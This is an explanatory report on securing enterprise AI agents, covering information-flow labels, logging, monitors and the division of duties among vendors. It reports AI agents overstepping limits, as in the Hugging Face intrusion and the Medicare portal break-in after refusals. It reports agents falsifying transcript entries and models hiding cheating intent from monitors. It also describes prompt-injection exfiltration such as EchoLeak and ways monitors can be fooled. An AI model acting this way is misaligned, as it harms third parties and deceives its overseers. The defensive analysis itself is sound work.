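Restrictive labels also tend to spread, which researchers call label creep. Once an agent has read one confidential file, everything it produces afterwards may count as confidential, so it can send hardly anything.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how sensitive labels spread in groups of agents, without running language models. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. When five agents communicated through a central coordinator and four of a task's 20 tool calls were sensitive, this share was about five percentage points higher than in an ideal arrangement. The increase occurred because the coordinator picked up labels from the messages it passed on. Direct links between agents reduced the spread but add connections to monitor. Linking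 every pair takes 10 connections for five agents and 190 for 20 agents.

Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped. The manufacturer could have a separate agent handle contracts, so that the agent answering routine delivery questions never picks up a confidential label. But Gregory and colleagues found that no arrangement could prevent label creep entirely, so a company also needs a safe way to remove labels.

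One way is to remove unnecessary labels. *Sightline* (2026) describes software that estimates which inputs influenced an agent's tool call and keeps only their labels. It removed more of the unnecessary labels than any of the seven other methods tested, the best of which removed 38.3%. No attack got past a rule that required trusted data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labels that record how much information from a source a result contains, not just whether it contains any.

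A planning model can also account for the rules from the start. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) introduces PRUDENTIA, a planner that uses information about which actions the rules will block to find a permitted route. It completed more tasks, with less human oversight, than earlier defences that enforced the same rules without giving them to the planner. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, finds that existing methods of enforcing such rules slow agents down substantially, which limits their use where people expect quick answers.

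### What products enforce

Commercial products mostly use simpler controls. Microsoft Purview lets a company put sensitivity labels such as "Confidential" on its files, write data-loss rules that stop certain information from being shared, and set up information barriers between groups of staff. Microsoft says its systems check these policies when an agent opens or shares content. FIDES also tracks labels through each step between opening and sharing.

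The protection also depends on who built the agent. Microsoft's own agents try to check access while running, but the company does not enforce this check for other companies' agents. It gives those agents the label and expects them to respect it. If the manufacturer built its purchasing agent outside Microsoft's platforms, the manufacturer's own software would have to keep a confidential contract out of the agent's replies.

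Microsoft also says that before its Sales Development Agent answers a customer, software outside the model removes unrelated or sensitive deal data from the model's input. The manufacturer could similarly withhold every other supplier's contract whenever its agent writes to a supplier, so that the model doesn't have those suppliers' prices to leak.

Google's paper suggests that its policy engine could stop an agent from sending external email after it has processed data from a known suspicious source, unless the user approves. Willison cites this rule with approval. It wouldn't help much if an attacker hijacked a familiar supplier's account, because nobody would yet consider that source suspicious.

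OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the ways an agent can send data out. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, limits the network requests that ChatGPT can make. This makes it harder for an attacker to extract data using hidden instructions, though the instructions can still reach the model. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said that the mode was meant for people at higher risk and somewhat reduced functionality. Willison likes the design, but infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker.

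Anthropic lets Claude's web-reading tool open only addresses that the user typed or that Claude's search tool returned. An earlier version also allowed links found on pages Claude had already opened. A researcher, Ayush Paul, used such links to extract a user's name, home city and employer, and Anthropic then stopped allowing them.

Lists of approved websites have similar weaknesses. Researchers found that products from Salesforce, Google and Anthropic each had an approved destination that an outsider could use to collect data. Before approving a site, a company should therefore ask who owns it and who can receive data there.

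### Separate memories

Paul extracted those details from Claude's memory of earlier conversations. An agent's memory can hold private data long after the task that needed it has ended. Díaz and colleagues suggest keeping each user's memory separate, and say that an agent may also need separate memories for different contexts with the same user. They also want users to be able to see and control what an agent remembers.

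Separating different users' data is easier than separating data from one user's different tasks. The purchasing agent could keep a memory for each buyer, and the software could load only the memory of the buyer making the request. But one buyer deals with many suppliers, so the agent could still learn a price while working on one supplier's contract and mention it in an email to another. A separate memory for each buyer and supplier would prevent this, but the agent could not then use its memory to compare suppliers. It could make those comparisons in a separate task that has no access to email.

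Memories also need labels. If the agent saves "Supplier A charges $4.10" without recording that the price came from a confidential contract, it may treat the price as ordinary information in a later task. A claim saved from an outside email should likewise stay labeled as untrusted until a buyer confirms it.

Shared files can also act as a kind of memory. Microsoft describes an agent's access as persistent and accumulative when the agent has its own identity. Any user can upload a file or forward an email to such an agent, which may later use it to answer someone else. A buyer who shares a contract to ask one question should therefore be able to withdraw it afterwards.

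### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. Aim Security discovered the flaw and disclosed it in June 2025. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, those instructions could lead Copilot to include internal information in its answer in a way that also sent it to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. This potentially exposed everything Copilot could read on the employee's behalf. Microsoft fixed the flaw in its own service and said that no customers had been affected.

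Copilot opened only material that the employee was allowed to read, so access control did not fail. But Copilot had all three parts of the trifecta, and nothing reliably stopped private data from leaving once an outsider's text had influenced the answer. Willison mentions similar attacks on GitHub and GitLab products in the same few weeks. He writes that vendors have promptly fixed almost all such flaws, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. This protects customers from the known attack, but the model remains just as easy to mislead.

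EchoLeak also casts doubt on the assumption in FIDES that an answer to the user is harmless. Costa and colleagues check only tool calls, although they say a deployer can add checks on answers. An answer can do harm if displaying it makes the user's program contact an outside website. Díaz and colleagues therefore recommend that the program clean the agent's output before displaying it, and check any web addresses it contains.

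A year later, in May 2026, Willison reported a related flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. It could email its own user without approval, and when the user opened such a message, it could contact outside websites and leak data, including links for downloading the user's files. The company should therefore block outside images and unapproved links in everything the purchasing agent writes, including its messages to buyers.

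### Missing labels and combined data

All of these controls depend on information that many companies don't have about their data. Costa and colleagues assume that labels already exist or that software can infer them. For example, they treat the sender and recipients of an email as its permitted readers, though they acknowledge that someone may have shared it more widely. If software treats an unlabelled contract as public, the agent may send it to anyone. Treating every unlabelled file as confidential is safer, but it will block a lot of harmless work until someone labels the files.

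Overshared files are hard to detect because their permissions look valid. Suppose someone in personnel mistakenly gave the whole company access to a salary spreadsheet. Few employees would come across it, but an agent that searches every available file could find it in seconds. Software that labels files based on their permissions will repeat the mistake. A company should check for such files before it connects an agent, and at first let the agent search only the folders it needs.

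Even if every file were labeled correctly, NIST's question about combined data would remain. FIDES gives combined data only the restrictions of its parts, so it would not stop the junior buyer from working out a contract price from order totals and delivery quantities. The manufacturer could write a special rule for that pair, but only if somebody noticed that together they reveal the price.

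## Observing what an agent does

Díaz and colleagues make observable actions Google's third principle for agents. They argue that without this visibility, nobody can diagnose a problem or be sure that the agent is acting faithfully. For example, a junior buyer might ask the purchasing agent for order totals on Monday and delivery quantities on Tuesday. An administrator who can see both requests has a chance of noticing that the answers together reveal a contract price.

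### Records, monitors and explanations

Observability is the degree to which people can see and reconstruct what an agent did and why. The word covers four things that a company may have to set up separately:

- A **record of actions** lists the agent's tool calls and their results. The software around the model writes it.
- A **record of reasoning** keeps the text that the model produces while working out what to do, often called its chain of thought.
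- **Live monitoring** means that a person or program examines the agent's activity as it happens and can raise an alarm.
- An **explanation to the user** is what the agent displays about its work, such as the sources it consulted or the action it intends to take.

If the agent orders from the wrong supplier at 2 a.m., the record of actions can prove it did so, and the record of reasoning may suggest why. Only live monitoring could stop the order before morning. The explanation is the easiest of the four to read but the least reliable, because the model writes it for the user. In most scenarios in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, a buyer who relied on the agent's final reply would have missed every successful attack.

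### What to record

Díaz and colleagues ask developers to log the inputs an agent receives, the tools it calls, the parameters it passes, the outputs and, ideally, its intermediate reasoning steps. They also want developers to state clearly whether each action only reads data or changes something, and whether it handles sensitive data.

These labels make a long log usable. The purchasing agent may open dozens of emails and contracts for every order it places. After a mistake, an investigator who filters for state-changing actions gets a short list of what the company may need to reverse. The policy engine can use the same label to select which calls to hold for approval. The sensitivity label matters more after a leak, when the investigator wants to know what the agent read.

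For the $340 order of replacement seals, with a senior buyer asking for 20 at the contract price of $17 each, the log might look like this:

| Entry | Time | Recorded by | Event | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:41:02 | Harness | Senior buyer asks for 20 seals from the usual supplier | Input, trusted |
| 2 | 10:41:05 | Contract system | Agent, acting for senior buyer, opens the seals contract | Read-only, sensitive |
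| 3 | 10:41:09 | Mail server | Agent, acting for senior buyer, opens the supplier's latest email | Read-only, untrusted content |
| 4 | 10:41:14 | Harness | Model writes: "Price agreed at $17, in stock, so order 20" | Reasoning |
| 5 | 10:41:15 | Policy engine | Agent proposes an order for 20 seals at $340; engine holds it for approval | Decision |
| 6 | 10:43:50 | Policy engine | Senior buyer approves | Approval |
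| 7 | 10:43:51 | Ordering system | Agent, acting for senior buyer, creates the order | State-changing |
| 8 | 10:43:53 | Harness | Agent tells the buyer that it has ordered the seals | Output |

The company can use this log to establish who authorised the order (entries 1 and 6), which data the agent used (2 and 3), and which tool it called with which values (5 and 7). Because the agent has its own identity, the company can also tell from entry 7 that the agent placed the order, rather than the buyer in person.

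The approval took 155 seconds, but the buyer may have spent nearly all of that time on the phone, or someone else may have approved the order from the buyer's computer. Entry 3 proves that the model received the supplier's text, but not that the text affected the order. The reason entry 4 gives for the order may not be the real or only one.

The company could investigate the email's influence by running the request again without it, in a test system that can't send orders. This requires the exact inputs and the model's version and settings, so a deployer should record them. One repeat would prove little, since a model may behave differently even on the same input, but a difference that persisted over 20 repeats would be informative.

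The labels can also be misleading, because they describe what developers expect a tool to do. In 2026, OpenAI's agents turned a service for installing software into a message board. Anyone who had dismissed calls to that service as routine would have missed the message board, so a company should also inspect a sample of the actions it considers harmless.

### Protecting the records

An agent with enough access could alter the log of its own mistakes. To prevent this, the company can send each entry to a separate server where the agent can add entries but not change or delete them. It can also make changes detectable with a chain of hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and any change to the data almost certainly changes the code. Each new code covers the latest entry and the previous code:

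**codeₙ = hash(codeₙ₋₁, entryₙ)**

If someone changes entry 5 in the seals log, the codes for entries 5 to 8 no longer match. The company has to keep a copy of the latest code somewhere else, because otherwise an intruder who controlled the whole log could recalculate the codes to match.

A hash chain protects an entry only after the software has written it, and by then the entry may already be false. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts from the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. Roughly 7% contained tool calls the agents falsified. The agents wrongly believed that the automatic scorer of their cybersecurity test would read the transcripts and disqualify them for cheating.

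All the falsification METR found was small in scale and easy to spot. It found no case of an agent successfully editing its transcript afterwards, although it couldn't rule this out. The test was unusual, and a purchasing agent has much less reason to falsify its log. Still, the result is a good reason to collect records from more than one system. In the seals log, the harness, mail server, policy engine, contract system and ordering system each write their own entries. If the policy engine records an order for 20 seals and the ordering system records 200, an investigator knows that something went wrong between them.

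METR also had to work with incomplete records. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent's run but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct those times. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' environments had restarted. Sending each entry to the log server immediately, with its own timestamp, would avoid both problems.

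### Connecting several agents' records

When the purchasing agent starts a freight agent to collect quotes, the company has two logs and needs a way to connect them. Otherwise, an investigator will have to use timestamps to guess which entries belong together.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for following requests through ordinary software, offers a common solution. Everything done for one request shares a trace identifier. Each step, called a span, also has its own identifier and usually records which step started it:

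| Step | Trace | Span | Started by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer asks the purchasing agent for an order with delivery | 7731 | A | None |
| Purchasing agent starts the freight agent | 7731 | B | A |
| Freight agent requests a quote from a carrier | 7731 | C | B |

An investigator can start from the carrier's quote and work back to the buyer. OpenTelemetry also has shared names for model calls, agents and tool calls, which make it easier to search logs from several vendors' products together. But a developer can follow the naming rules and still produce an incomplete log, for example by leaving out the quantity and price of an order.

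The identifiers also work only when each agent passes them on. The agents in the Hugging Face attack communicated through a channel that OpenAI had not planned, so nothing in the system's design linked a message to its readers. METR checked how complete its transcripts were by taking 100 random messages and searching for the action that wrote each one. It concluded that it had the transcripts behind well over 95% of the main message board's activity. The company that runs the agents can do the same, though it takes some investigation.

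### How far to trust written reasoning

The agents' recorded reasoning helped explain the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent that recognised it was attacking a third party, "potentially outside intended scope", and continued because it still wanted the solution. Other agents wrote that the attack was wrong and refused to join. METR also concluded from the reasoning that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal an answer key, although a list of commands alone might have looked like ordinary theft.

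In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and examined the cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, but the experiment shows that reasoning can look complete while omitting what decided the answer. If a flattering phrase in a supplier's email influenced the purchasing agent's choice, the agent's reasoning might mention only the delivery date.

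A model's written reasoning can be useful to a monitor even when it is incomplete. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a model monitoring another model's reasoning caught much more cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only its actions. They also found that, with enough training based on the monitor's verdicts, the monitored model continued to cheat but stopped revealing its intention. A developer that wants to keep reasoning useful as evidence should therefore be careful about penalising what a model writes in it.

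The two findings are compatible. If an agent writes that it lacks permission and then acts anyway, investigators have strong evidence of a problem, but finding nothing suspicious is only weak evidence that all is well. Difficult tasks may produce more revealing reasoning, because a model that has to work through many steps tends to write them down, whereas a single phrase can bias a choice between two suppliers without any such steps.

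The evidence may also get worse as models improve. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. A month earlier, it had required monitoring of reasoning for all internal work in which Astra-class models use tools. Its requirement for other models was narrower. OpenAI therefore relies most on this safeguard where it has reported that it is weaker, which makes separate checks on actions more important.

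A deployer may not have the full reasoning, since some vendors give customers only a summary. Even METR, which read the original text inside OpenAI, could publish only 30 unaltered excerpts because OpenAI wanted to protect its intellectual property. If the purchasing agent's log contains a summary, the manufacturer should label it as one, because the separate software that wrote it may have left out an important sentence.

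### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI had records of much of what its agents were doing before they attacked Hugging Face, and several people had seen signs of trouble. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August 2026.

| Date | Event | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handle the July incident do not learn of the board's existence or significance |
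| 27 June | A security tool flags suspicious activity on the internal network | Responders trace it to a cybersecurity test and find the message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert follows the failure of the shared software service | Responders find that agents have taken control of the service, then take it offline and rebuild it; tests resume on 7 July |
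| 8–13 July | Agents reach the internet again, and break into Hugging Face from 11 July | OpenAI does not detect the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident | The next day, OpenAI contacts it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data is affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual use of credentials | OpenAI starts to stop the tests |
| 20 July | Credentials that the agents collected match ones that Hugging Face has already replaced | OpenAI connects the two incidents and informs Hugging Face |

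OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report as an admission that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI says some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

On 27 June, the tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the right test. The failures were in the decision that followed and in the transfer of knowledge from one team to another, so better logging alone would not have fixed them. OpenAI recognised the attack when it compared its own evidence with Hugging Face's. A company that investigates an agent's behaviour should therefore contact the services the agent used, since their logs may contain evidence that its own logs lack.

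OpenAI already had software that monitored models' reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about their plans. But OpenAI had already improved its monitoring of this kind of behaviour using what it learned from the incident, so the claim is weak evidence of how well the monitors would detect something new. Somebody would also have had to stop the test in response to the alert, and nobody did so after the alert of 27 June.

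In June, the test continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop it. OpenAI has since changed what responders should do when they are unsure. Its monitoring system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

An hour may still be too long. On 11 July, the agents were sharing Hugging Face's internal credentials with one another 26 minutes after the first confirmed disclosure of its internal data. OpenAI is working on software that ends a test automatically if the people it alerts don't respond quickly.

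### The Medicare portal

A second case went unnoticed for much longer. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after the portal had refused it some information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* adds that the agent also wrote files to an internal server.

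OpenAI found the intrusion on 11 August, while reviewing its models' behaviour after the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion.

| Period | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June to 11 August | 54 days | Neither OpenAI nor the government had noticed |
| 11 August to 10 September | 30 days | OpenAI |
| 10 to 15 September | 5 days | OpenAI and, once it had read the email, Services Australia, which runs the portal |
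| 15 to 24 September | 9 days | Also the Australian Signals Directorate, and later ministers |

The government disclosed the intrusion on 24 September. Better monitoring might have shortened the first period, but the other delays came from people deciding whom to tell and how. OpenAI sent its notice to an address that researchers use to report security flaws. Staff check that inbox once a day, according to a Reuters report relayed by Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) cites emails and texts showing delays in Canberra as well.

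The Australian government, which owns the portal, also failed to detect the intrusion. In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says the investigation will also examine why. He described the portal's blocks as repeatedly telling the agent "no". Repeated refusals followed by success are a useful warning sign that both sides could have watched for. If the contract system refuses the purchasing agent a file and the agent gets the same information elsewhere a minute later, someone should review the two log entries together.

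OpenAI says it now reports improper access faster. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now watches models in real time during tests, and that an alarm sounds if they use the internet in an unexpected way. He said this allowed OpenAI to notify the state of New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours. Infobae's account does not make clear whether the 48 hours began with the access or with its discovery. The difference matters because the Medicare notice came 84 days after the access and 30 days after its discovery.

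In November, Albanese accepted the recommendations of a government review of the case. They include compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within set time limits, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. The government's announcement did not specify those limits or define when a model counts as out of control. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have shortened the 30 days after discovery in this case, but not the 54 days before it.

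### Automated monitors and their limits

Nobody can read everything a busy agent does, so companies use software to choose what people should see. Simple monitors apply fixed rules, such as raising an alarm after 20 orders in an hour. Others use a language model to read the agent's actions, its reasoning or both. Such a model might detect that an agent has started to favour one supplier for no clear reason.

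Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms, because harmful actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others would raise 9 correct alarms and about 500 false ones, so only about one alarm in 57 would be real. Staff who have dismissed dozens of false alarms may well dismiss a real one, so a company should test how its staff respond to alarms as well as how accurate the monitor is.

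Monitoring also costs money. A monitor that reads everything the agent reads processes about as much text, so using an equally expensive model could nearly double the bill. METR used roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to study the attack, or about $300 per transcript. Routine monitoring should cost much less, since METR also ran experiments and many transcripts were millions of tokens long. The manufacturer could save money by having a small model check every state-changing action and a larger one examine whatever the small model flags as suspicious.

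A monitor built on the same model as the agent may have the same blind spots. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack. Sol made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR worried that Sol's summaries were too charitable to the agents. METR noticed no deliberate deception by Sol, but was not confident that it would have detected any.

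Prompt injection can also affect both the agent and its monitor. If the monitor reads the supplier's email to judge whether the agent handled it correctly, it reads the hidden instructions too. Using a different company's model for the monitor helps only if the attack doesn't work on both models.

Vendors disagree about what a monitor should read. Anthropic's auto mode hides the agent's explanations from its classifier, while OpenAI's monitors read the agent's reasoning because it may reveal the agent's intentions. Both choices are reasonable because the two systems have different powers. A check that can allow an action needs protection from persuasion. If a monitor can only raise an alarm, persuading it to stay silent does less damage, as long as a separate check still has to approve the action.

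Monitoring actions alone would also have helped at Hugging Face. OpenAI's programming product has an automatic reviewer that checks risky tool calls before they run. In early tests, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. A deployer can use this kind of check even if it cannot see a model's full reasoning.

### The privacy cost of full records

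A complete log can become one of the most sensitive files in a company. If the log for the seals order includes the text of the contract, anyone who can read the log can learn the price, even if they aren't allowed to open the contract. Díaz and colleagues therefore ask developers to protect sensitive data in logs. For the same reason, OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI advise against recording prompts and outputs by default.

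The company could keep two records. The first would contain times, identities, tools, amounts and references to documents, and the security team could search it freely. The second would hold the full text of emails, contracts and reasoning in encrypted form. Anyone opening it would have to give a reason, and their access would be logged. Most investigations could begin with the first record, but finding out why the agent acted would probably require the second.

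Deleting the full text quickly protects privacy but can destroy evidence. OpenAI discovered the Medicare intrusion after 54 days, and might never have found out if a rule had required it to delete transcripts after 30. Anthropic's search in July found incidents from April. In October, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian committee that the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar cases involving Australian sites, Infobae reports. Anthropic could run that search only because it had kept the records, many of them presumably of conversations with people who had done nothing wrong.

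The purchasing agent's log also records when buyers start work, what they ask and how many seconds they take to approve an order. A manager could use the approval times to check whether buyers read what they approve, or to rank them by speed, which would encourage them to read less. Shavit and colleagues anticipated that companies adopting their practices might face conflicts between safety, usability, privacy and cost. The manufacturer should decide what it may use the log for before it starts recording, and tell the buyers.

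## Who must implement the principles and how anyone can check

By the time its purchasing agent is running properly, the manufacturer has appointed a sponsor, set spending limits, labelled its contracts, searched the shared drive for old passwords and decided who may read the log. The vendors wrote the principles, but the manufacturer has done most of this work. It had to do some of it itself, since only the manufacturer knows whether a $600 order is unusual. But it can't see inside the model it rents, and it has few ways to check its vendors' claims about their products.

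### Dividing the work

The table assigns each task to a party that could carry it out, either the model developer, the platform vendor (which sells the software that runs an agent or manages its identity), the deployer or the user. No vendor has published this division. The last column shows which tasks vendors assign to the customer in their documents and which they assign to no one.

| Requirement | Who should do it | What they need from others | Where vendors' documents leave it |
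|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable human | Deployer | A directory that rejects agents without a sponsor (platform vendor) | Customer |
| Approval | Deployer lists the actions; user reads each request | Requests that state the action's effect (platform vendor) | Customer |
| Limited powers | Deployer | Limits that work outside the model (platform vendor) | Customer |
| Resistance to prompt injection | Model developer | Screening of what the agent reads (platform vendor) | Developer, with no guarantee |
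| Identity | Platform vendor issues it; deployer registers every agent | Users who don't lend agents their passwords | Nobody, for agents from outside companies |
| Data protection | Deployer labels files; platform vendor enforces the labels | Users who share only what a task needs | Customer, for agents the platform vendor did not build |
| Logging | Platform vendor keeps the record; deployer reads it | Access to the model's reasoning (model developer) | Customer |
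| Ability to stop | Platform vendor builds the control; deployer practises using it | Users who report odd behaviour | Nobody, for an agent spread over several vendors' systems |
| Independent testing | Model developer and platform vendor commission it | An agreed method | Nobody |

Anthropic encourages customers to think carefully about which tools and data they give an agent, which permissions they grant it and which environments they let it work in. These decisions cover all four components of an agent except the model. Anthropic adds that security depends on choices by every party involved, but it does not say which party should make which choice.

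Microsoft is more explicit about the limits of its role. Agent 365 governs agents but "doesn't control internal behavior". For agents other than its own, Microsoft checks access at runtime only if they use a service called Work IQ, and only "where feasible". It does not dictate how partners build their agents, so the customer has to find out whether a partner followed its guidance.

Google has turned its principles into a questionnaire for a deployer's security staff, the *Agent Risk Self Assessment*. Its seven yes-or-no questions cover identity, observability, user control, the model's built-in safety, limits on tools, screening of inputs and outputs, and testing. Google does not collect the answers, and it disclaims liability for any loss from using the page. The questions are a sensible checklist, but the manufacturer could answer the one about the model's safeguards against prompt injection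 only by repeating what the developer had told it. Google explains how the control reduces risk for every question except the one on testing, where it repeats the question instead.

Customers who build agents without writing code may get the least help. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents, 13 of them on platforms for automating business work. For seven of those 13, it records optional guardrails that the customer can set up, but no sandbox or other containment. On one platform, HubSpot's Breeze, a customer creates an agent by filling in a template. Approval is on by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it. A sales manager can therefore set up an agent in an afternoon and not know that doing so brings a deployer's duties.

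Staufer and colleagues describe such an agent as a joint product. The platform cannot foresee every use, and the customer cannot inspect the model, so neither has all the relevant information when something goes wrong.

### Licences

Microsoft makes agent identities available to every customer of Entra, its directory service, but charges extra for most of the controls that act on those identities. A customer can get the last four controls in the table by buying either the licence listed or Microsoft 365 E5, one of Microsoft's larger licence bundles.

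| Control | Licence |
|---|---|
| Agent identities | Included for all Entra customers |
| Agents that work across Microsoft 365 services | Agent 365, for each user |
| Conditional access, which can block an agent from a resource | Entra ID P1 |
| Detection of risky behaviour | Entra ID P2 |
| Identity governance | Entra ID P1 |
| Network controls | Entra Internet Access, separately or in the Entra Suite |

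A manufacturer without these licences could still list the purchasing agent in its directory, but Microsoft's software would not block the agent if it behaved suspiciously at 3 a.m. The manufacturer could partly compensate with a spending cap in the ordering system and a mail rule limiting which addresses the agent can write to. Both would work whichever directory the company used.

Even a control that comes with a product may need someone to set it up. Agents in Microsoft's Copilot Studio get identities automatically only after an administrator turns on a setting. In Microsoft Foundry, a platform for developers, all the agents in a project share one identity until someone publishes them. Until then, the company's log can't show which agent acted, just as it can't when agents share an API key.

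### Agents spread over several vendors

Few deployers get everything from one company. The manufacturer might rent its model from Anthropic, manage the agent's identity in Microsoft's directory, run the harness on Amazon's servers and buy the ordering system from a fourth firm. Disabling the agent in Microsoft's directory would not stop the process on Amazon's servers, and any service that had issued its own API key would still accept that key. Someone at the manufacturer has to write down what to switch off at each vendor and test that the steps work.

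Shared protocols do more to connect agents than to control them. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 agents support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and six support a protocol for communicating with other agents. Anthropic has donated MCP to a foundation so that no single company owns it. Security features in a common protocol can reach every product that adopts them. But the protocol does not settle who must log a request from one vendor's agent to another's tool, or who pays if the request was a mistake.

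An agent that belongs to another company is harder to check. NIST may leave outside agents from untrusted sources to a later stage of its identity project, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*.

### Agents that nobody registered

A company can only control the agents it knows about. Employees can sign up for a browser agent themselves, and a product the IT department approved years ago can become an agent through an update. Of the 30 products in the index, 24 launched or received major agent features in 2024 or 2025.

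Network monitoring will find some of these agents. Seven of the 30 publish stable identifiers and internet addresses that let a website or an IT department recognise their traffic. Six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, so that the receiving website can verify where they came from. A company looking for unregistered agents should search its expense claims and the list of applications that employees have connected to their work accounts, as well as its network traffic.

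Reliable independent figures for 2026 on how many organisations keep an inventory of their agents or restrict them are hard to find. The better-known surveys measure adoption. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from June and July 2025, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. They caution that such reports are prone to conflicts of interest and hype. The 62% also does not measure control, since it would include both an organisation running one supervised trial and an organisation with hundreds of forgotten agents.

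Small organisations have all these problems but nobody whose job is to solve them. A firm of 15 people is unlikely to have a security practitioner to fill in Google's questionnaire. Its most realistic protection is to give the agent less to do. An agent that can draft orders but not send them needs no policy engine, and the firm's owner can act as its sponsor and administrator and read its log.

### What developers disclose about safety

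A deployer that can't inspect a product might rely on what its developer publishes. The AI Agent Index is the most detailed check of how much developers disclose. Staufer and colleagues used public documents and correspondence with developers to record 45 pieces of information about each of the 30 agents as of 31 December 2025. They could not fill in 227 of the 1,350 fields. Most of the gaps were in safety, where they found no information for 135 of 240 fields (56%).

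| Type of agent | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|
| Business platforms (13) | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents (5) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat applications with tools (12) | 42 of 96 (44%) |

The business platforms, which are closest to what the manufacturer would buy, did worst. Agents ranged from Claude Code, which had information in all eight safety fields, to those from Moonshot AI and Manus, which had it in one.

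For 25 of the 30 agents, the developers disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about outside testing. Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Nearly all the agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A model's card describes how it behaved in its developer's tests, with the developer's harness, but an agent built on that model may have different tools, a different memory and weaker limits. Staufer and colleagues warn that regulators and buyers could be falsely reassured by documents that cover only the model.

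Certificates are more common than test results, and 25 of the 30 agents had at least one documented compliance standard. Most of these standards cover how a company manages information security in general, so a vendor can be certified without testing whether a hidden instruction in an email can make its agent spend money. HubSpot had an outside company penetration-test Breeze, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results.

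A lack of published information does not prove that a product lacks safeguards. A vendor may test its product thoroughly and publish nothing, or show the results only to large customers under a confidentiality agreement. The researchers read only English and Mandarin documents and left out agents built for one field, so the index would not include a specialised purchasing product. They also gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries. About a quarter replied, and four made substantive comments. A developer with good unpublished results could easily have mentioned them then, so failing to do so is some evidence that a developer had none.

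The first edition of *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) had already found plenty of information about what agents could do and little about their safety. The two editions used different criteria for choosing agents, so comparing them can't show whether disclosure has improved. *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, the University of Cambridge's summary of the second edition, describes disclosure as "dangerously lagging". The data are almost a year old, and some of the products have changed a lot since.

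### Why tests are hard to compare

Besides disclosing more, companies would need to measure the same things. Anthropic complains that there is no standard, independently verified test for prompt injection or for how reliably agents admit uncertainty. A deployer therefore can't compare two vendors' claims that their agents ask when they should. Anthropic wants NIST and industry groups to maintain shared benchmarks and encourage more third-party testing.

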